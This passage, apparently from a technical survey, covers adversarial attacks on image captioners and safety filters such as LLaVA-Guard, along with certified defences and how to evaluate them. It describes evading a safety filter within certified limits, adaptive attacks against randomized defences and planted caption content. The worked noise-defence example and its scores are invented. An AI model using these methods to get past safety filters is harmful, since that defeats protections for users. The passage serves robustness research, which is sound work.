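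### Image and text changed together

A captioner may also receive text that an attacker controls, such as the words around a picture on a web page. Separate certificates for the image and the text don't guarantee robustness when both change, because each holds only if the other input stays the same. Two changes that are harmless alone may together reverse the vote.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee that covers changes to the image and text together. The method adds Gaussian noise to the image and randomly replaces some of the text's tokens. The proof ranks every combination of noisy image and noisy text by how much more likely the attack makes it, then assumes the worst case, in which all the votes for the right answer come from the lowest-ranked combinations.

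The method was tested on LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter that labels an image and its text safe or unsafe. On 100 examples in which the image and text were each harmless alone but unsafe together, the average certified image radius was 3.99 when the text had to stay unchanged and 3.76 when an attacker could also add one token to it. At an image radius of 0.5 and three added tokens, the method certified 38% of examples with a noise level of σ = 0.5. With five or more added tokens, it certified almost none.

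These radii look much larger than 1.16 mainly because Delattre and colleagues don't require a majority. The filter counts an input as unsafe if the probability of an "unsafe" verdict exceeds 0.0046%, or about one noisy copy in 22,000. For an image-only certificate, the radius with a threshold τ is

R = σ · ( Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ) )

When σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, lowering τ from 50% to 0.0046% raises the radius from 1.16 to 3.12 without changing the model or its votes.

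The low threshold, which Delattre and colleagues call conservative, is hard to use in practice. At the edge of the certified range, a filter that checks 10,000 copies would get no "unsafe" verdicts about 63% of the time. A filter this sensitive might also block many harmless inputs, which the certified examples can't show because they are all inputs it should block. In a test on 20 examples, an adaptive attack within the certified limits appears to have raised the average share of "safe" verdicts to 74%. That would have reversed a typical majority vote, though it doesn't violate the certificate.

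The joint certificate took about 500 seconds per input on an H100 GPU, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) still describes certifying the whole path from image and text to generated words as challenging.

### Certifying one property of a caption

A developer could certify one property of the caption instead of its whole meaning, for example that it contains no web address. A simple program can check this with few errors, and captions of most clean photographs contain no web address. The votes would be nearly unanimous, so the radius would be about 1.60 with 10,000 copies at σ = 0.5. The system would also have to return a caption from the winning group, because the caption of any one noisy copy might still contain a web address.

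For this property, however, a filter that deletes every web address from the output gives a stronger guarantee. It works against perturbations of any size, and the model needs to generate only one caption. Smoothing is useful when the right answer depends on the picture. For example, a blind reader may want the address on a photographed poster, and a filter would remove it along with any planted one. A certificate could guarantee that small changes to the image don't affect whether the system reports an address. However, a planted address could still replace the real one unless the vote also compares the addresses.

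The same method could certify that a caption mentions a dog, or that it doesn't tell the reader to do anything. Each property needs its own count, but the system can use the same noisy captions for all of them. If it certifies ten properties with a 0.1% chance of error each, the chance that any certificate is wrong is at most 1%. All ten properties are guaranteed to hold together only within the smallest of the ten radii. An attacker can still change anything in the caption that isn't certified. For example, if the mention of a dog is certified but the mention of a sofa isn't, the attacker could make the caption say the dog is on a train.

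## Comparing defences across papers and reporting the result

No certificate guarantees a captioner's whole caption against perturbations of up to 4/255, so a developer choosing a defence against perturbations of that size has to compare scores measured under attack. These scores usually come from different papers, and the same defence can score more than twice as high in one paper as in another.

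### One defence, five scores

FARE-4, the encoder fine-tuned at 4/255, is a common baseline. Schlarmann and colleagues tested it when they introduced it, and Malik and colleagues retested it in 2026. Hossain and Imteaj compared it with Sim-CLIP in two tests, and Hossain and Imteaj compared it with SLADE in that paper's supplement. These are the CIDEr scores on COCO, all at 4/255:

| Test | Captioner | Attack | Images | Original CLIP, clean / attacked | FARE-4, clean / attacked |
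|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE's own | LLaVA-7B, 224 × 224 pixels | APGD ensemble, 100 steps per attack | 500 | 115.5 / 3.1 | 102.4 / 40.9 |
| 2026 retest | LLaVA-7B, 336 × 336 pixels, retrained with each encoder | one APGD attack, 100 steps | 500 | 121.3 / 12.9 | 108.7 / 67.2 |
| Sim-CLIP, targeted | LLaVA-7B | targeted, steps unspecified | 20 for each of 5 texts | – / 0 | – / 75.3 |
| Sim-CLIP, untargeted | LLaVA-7B | unspecified | 500 | 121.9 / 13.5 | 119.4 / 83.5 |
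| SLADE supplement | LLaVA-13B | unspecified | unspecified | 125.9 / 17.5 | 124.4 / 90.5 |

The attack probably explains most of the difference between 40.9 and 67.2. Malik and colleagues used larger images and retrained LLaVA, but without an attack their captioner performs much like the 2024 one. Its clean score is about 6 points higher with either encoder, and its F1 score with FARE-4 on POPE, which tests for hallucinated objects, is 77.1 compared with 76.3. At 8/255, where Malik and colleagues ran both attacks, the ensemble lowered FARE-4's score by 30.6 points more than the single attack did. If the difference were the same at 4/255, the ensemble would lower the 67.2 to about 37, close to the 40.9 in FARE's own test.

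The size of the language model explains much less. Hossain and Imteaj's untargeted scores for FARE-4 differ by 7 points between the 7B model (83.5) and the 13B model (90.5). The two models also differ by 7 points on adversarial images made against OpenFlamingo (108.2 and 115.2). If the attacks in the two papers were alike, model size accounts for about 7 of the nearly 50 points between 40.9 and 90.5.

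Part of the spread in scores exists before any attack. With FARE-4, LLaVA-13B has a clean score of 101.4 in Schlarmann and colleagues' test and 124.4 in Hossain and Imteaj's. With the original encoder, the two teams' scores differ by only 6.8 points. Different images or scoring code would probably have moved both encoders' scores by similar amounts, so the teams may have used different versions of FARE-4 or installed it differently. But their scores for LLaVA-7B with FARE-4 on the images made against OpenFlamingo are almost identical, at 108.8 and 108.2, which is evidence against that explanation. Settling the question would require running both teams' code on the same weights.

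The 75.3 from the targeted test measures something else, because a failed targeted attack may leave the caption fairly accurate. The undefended captioner scored 0 in that test because it wrote the target text, which shares almost no informative words with the human captions. The 0 therefore doesn't mean that this attack was stronger than the one that left a score of 3.1.

However, FARE-4 scored lower in this test than in the same paper's untargeted test. So did Sim-CLIP, which scored 84.7 in this test and 90.3 in the untargeted one. This is strange because an untargeted attack is designed directly to spoil the caption, so it should do more damage. The difference may be due to the two tests using different images, but a weak untargeted attack could also produce it.

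### What the undefended captioner reveals

In the four untargeted tests, the undefended captioner scored 3.1, 12.9, 13.5 and 17.5, and FARE-4 scored 40.9, 67.2, 83.5 and 90.5 respectively. Weaker attacks inflate the defended score more than the undefended one. Between FARE's own test and the 2026 retest, the undefended score rose by 9.8 points and FARE-4's by 26.3.

It might seem that a reader could correct for a weak attack by subtracting the undefended score or by dividing the robust score by the clean one. Neither works here:

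| Test | FARE-4 minus original CLIP | Share of FARE-4's clean score kept |
|---|---|---|
| FARE's own | 37.8 | 40% |
| 2026 retest | 54.3 | 62% |
| Sim-CLIP, untargeted | 70.0 | 70% |
| SLADE supplement | 73.0 | 73% |

Both measures still nearly double as the attacks get weaker. A low undefended score doesn't guarantee a comparable test either. In *Double Visual Defense*, the ensemble reduced the undefended captioner to 4.4 points but left FARE-4 with 52.8, about 12 more than in FARE's own test. To compare two defences fairly, an evaluator has to attack both again under the same conditions.

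### A ranking that reversed

Sim-CLIP and FARE show what can happen when another team does this. The scores are for the versions trained at 4/255:

| COCO test | Sim-CLIP | FARE |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and Imteaj, targeted, 4/255 | 84.7 | 75.3 |
| Hossain and Imteaj, untargeted, 4/255 | 90.3 | 83.5 |
| Malik and colleagues, single APGD, 4/255 | 60.7 | 67.2 |
| Malik and colleagues, single APGD, 8/255 | 38.1 | 48.6 |
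| Malik and colleagues, ensemble, 8/255 | 15.0 | 17.9 |

Sim-CLIP outperforms FARE in both tests in the paper that introduced Sim-CLIP, but does worse in all three later tests. Even on clean images, it leads by 122.3 to 119.4 in the original paper but trails by 106.8 to 108.7 in the later results.

Attack strength alone is an unlikely explanation, because at 4/255 the two untargeted attacks left the undefended captioner with similar scores, 13.5 and 12.9. Retraining is a more plausible cause. Malik and colleagues trained new versions of both encoders using the original code for each, then trained LLaVA to work with each encoder. If anything, training LLaVA this way should have helped Sim-CLIP. Sim-CLIP's loss doesn't keep clean vectors close to CLIP's, but a retrained connecting layer can adapt to the new vectors.

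The retest is the better evidence about the two training methods. Malik and colleagues specified their attack, and they had little reason to favour FARE over Sim-CLIP because they were promoting a different defence. But a developer who wants to install the original Sim-CLIP encoder in an unmodified LLaVA still lacks a strong test of that combination.

FARE's advantage in the retest also doesn't hold for every task. Under the ensemble at 8/255, Sim-CLIP answers more VQAv2 questions correctly (21.8% against 19.1%), while FARE does much better on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people about their own photographs (23.9% against 13.2%).

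### How much depends on the choice of images

CIDEr varies a lot from one caption to the next, so an average over a few images depends heavily on which images the evaluator picked.

Suppose that the scores for individual images have a standard deviation of 60 points. The standard error of an average over n images is then 60/√n, and the 95% margin is about 1.96 times that. For the difference between two defences, the margin depends on whether the evaluator tested both on the same photographs:

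| Images | One defence's score | Difference, separate photographs | Difference, same photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±23.5 | ±33.3 | ±16.6 |
| 200 | ±8.3 | ±11.8 | ±5.9 |
| 500 | ±5.3 | ±7.4 | ±3.7 |

The last column assumes a correlation of 0.75 between the two defences' scores. Some photographs are easier than others for both captioners. Subtracting the scores photograph by photograph removes much of this shared variation, which here halves the margin. Each defence still needs its own adversarial version of every photograph.

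An evaluator doesn't have to assume a standard deviation or a correlation. A paired bootstrap estimates the margin from the scores themselves:

1. For each photograph, subtract one defence's robust score from the other's.
2. Draw as many photographs as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Average their differences.
3. Repeat the second step 10,000 times.
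4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the averages. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

With only five photographs, the differences might be 20, −5, 0, 12 and −17, which average 2. One draw might include the first photograph twice and leave out the second, for an average of 7. Another might include the second and fifth photographs twice and the fourth once, for an average of −6.4. The averages vary so much that a lead of 2 points is no evidence that one defence is better. The evaluator should keep CIDEr's rarity weights fixed during the resampling. Otherwise, the same caption's score would change from draw to draw.

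Wang and colleagues found that DAFT led FARE by 2.9 points at 4/255, using 1,000 images. Suppose the lead at 8/255 is 1.8 points. Under the same assumptions, the margin for 1,000 images is ±2.6, so the interval runs from −0.8 to 4.4 and FARE could be the better defence. The interval would exclude zero with about 2,100 images. However, DAFT includes FARE's loss, so the two captioners may make similar mistakes. With a correlation of 0.9, the margin shrinks to ±1.7 and the interval just excludes zero. Readers can't tell from the two averages alone which case applies, so a paper that claims such a gain needs to report the paired interval.

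On the original assumptions, FARE's lead of 6.5 points over Sim-CLIP in the retest is too large to be explained by the choice of 500 images, but its lead of about 3 points under the ensemble could be. Scores near the minimum probably vary less than assumed here, so the second lead may be more reliable than it looks.

The same problem affects targeted attacks. If none of 25 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 11%. That limit falls to 1.5% if none of 200 attempts succeeds, and to 0.6% if none of 500 does.

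These intervals don't include the error from a weak attack. A score of 90 with a margin of ±5 can be far too high if the attack missed most of the harmful perturbations. The intervals also leave out random variation in training, since a second encoder trained in the same way may be slightly better or worse. Developers with enough compute can estimate that variation by training and attacking several copies.

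### An invented defence, from claim to result

The defence in this example and all its scores are invented. A developer has a LLaVA-7B captioner with an adversarially fine-tuned encoder and adds random noise to each image before encoding it. The developer writes down a claim before testing:

*On COCO at 4/255, the noise raises the average CIDEr by at least 10 points against an untargeted attacker who has the weights and the code but can't predict the next noise.*

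The claim is about the noise, so the right comparison is the same captioner without noise. An undefended captioner shows whether each attack works. The developer picks 500 photographs for all the tests and scores the noisy captioner on several new draws per image:

| Test | Original encoder | Fine-tuned encoder | Fine-tuned encoder and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 118 | 106 | 103 |
| Fixed set, made against the original encoder | 3 | 104 | 102 |
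| Single attack, 100 APGD steps | 9 | 63 | 84 |
| Attack ensemble | 3 | 40 | 71 |
| Adaptive attack, 1,000 steps | 2 | 36 | 41 |

On clean images, the noise lowers the score by 3 points, with a paired interval of 1 to 5. The images in the fixed set have little effect on either captioner with the fine-tuned encoder, so they can't show whether the noise helps.

Under the single attack, the noise seems to add 21 points, but the undefended captioner still scores 9, which suggests the attack is too weak. The ensemble lowers the undefended captioner's score to the floor, and the apparent gain from the noise rises to 31 points. A developer who stopped testing here would report three times the claimed gain.

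The ensemble isn't designed for random defences, so the developer builds an adaptive attack. This attack averages the gradient over 20 draws of the noise, starts from an attack on the encoder, and checks several draws before dropping an image. The developer runs the same attack, without the averaging, on the noise-free captioner. For each image, the developer keeps the most damaging perturbation from any test.

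The gain falls to 5 points, with an interval of 1.5 to 8.5. Doubling the number of steps lowers the noisy captioner's score by another 0.6 points, and doubling the number of draws lowers it by 0.4. Both drops are below the 1-point limit the developer set beforehand. None of the usual signs of a failed attack appears.

The original claim has failed, because even the top of the interval is below 10. The developer can report that the noise raised the score by about 5 points under this attack and lowered it by 3 on clean images. By the weighted average used earlier, the noise is worth adding only if more than three eighths of the images are adversarial. A stronger attack could shrink or remove the gain.

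The adaptive attack on the noisy captioner also takes 200 times as many gradient computations as the single attack. The single attack takes 100 for each of 500 images, or 50,000 in total. The adaptive attack takes 1,000 steps per image with 20 draws per step, or 10 million in total. If the developer had only had enough computing time for the single attack, they would have reported a gain of 21 points.

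### What to include in the report

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the test and to judge whether a better attack might change the result. A report on a captioner's robustness should include:

- the claim, with the attacker's goal, budget and knowledge of the defence, and whether the developer wrote it before or after seeing the results
- the captioner's exact version, including the encoder's weights, the image size, the language model, the prompt and any parts the developer retrained
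- the list of test images and how the evaluator chose them, with clean and robust scores for those same images
- the scores of the undefended captioner and of the strongest available baseline, both under the same attacks as the defence
- the attack's loss, target captions, number of steps, step size, starting points, numerical precision and rule for dropping images
- the changes made to adapt the attack to the defence, and the effect of doubling the number of steps and random draws
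- the scoring code, the score for captions unrelated to the images, and the treatment of refusals
- paired intervals for every difference the report relies on
- some of the captions written under attack, including failures chosen at random
- the computing effort for training the defence, running it and attacking it

The report should give the computing effort in gradient computations as well as hours, and name the type of processor. Hours alone can mislead. The older attack on OpenFlamingo, for example, took almost eight times as long as the ensemble but did less damage.

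The evaluator should publish the code, the weights, the adversarial images and the score for each image. The weights matter most, because an outsider needs them to attack the defended captioner itself. With the score for each image, other researchers can compute a paired confidence interval for the difference between this defence and a new one tested on the same photographs. The code that Schlarmann and colleagues released made the 2026 retest possible, and Malik and colleagues promise to release their code and weights.
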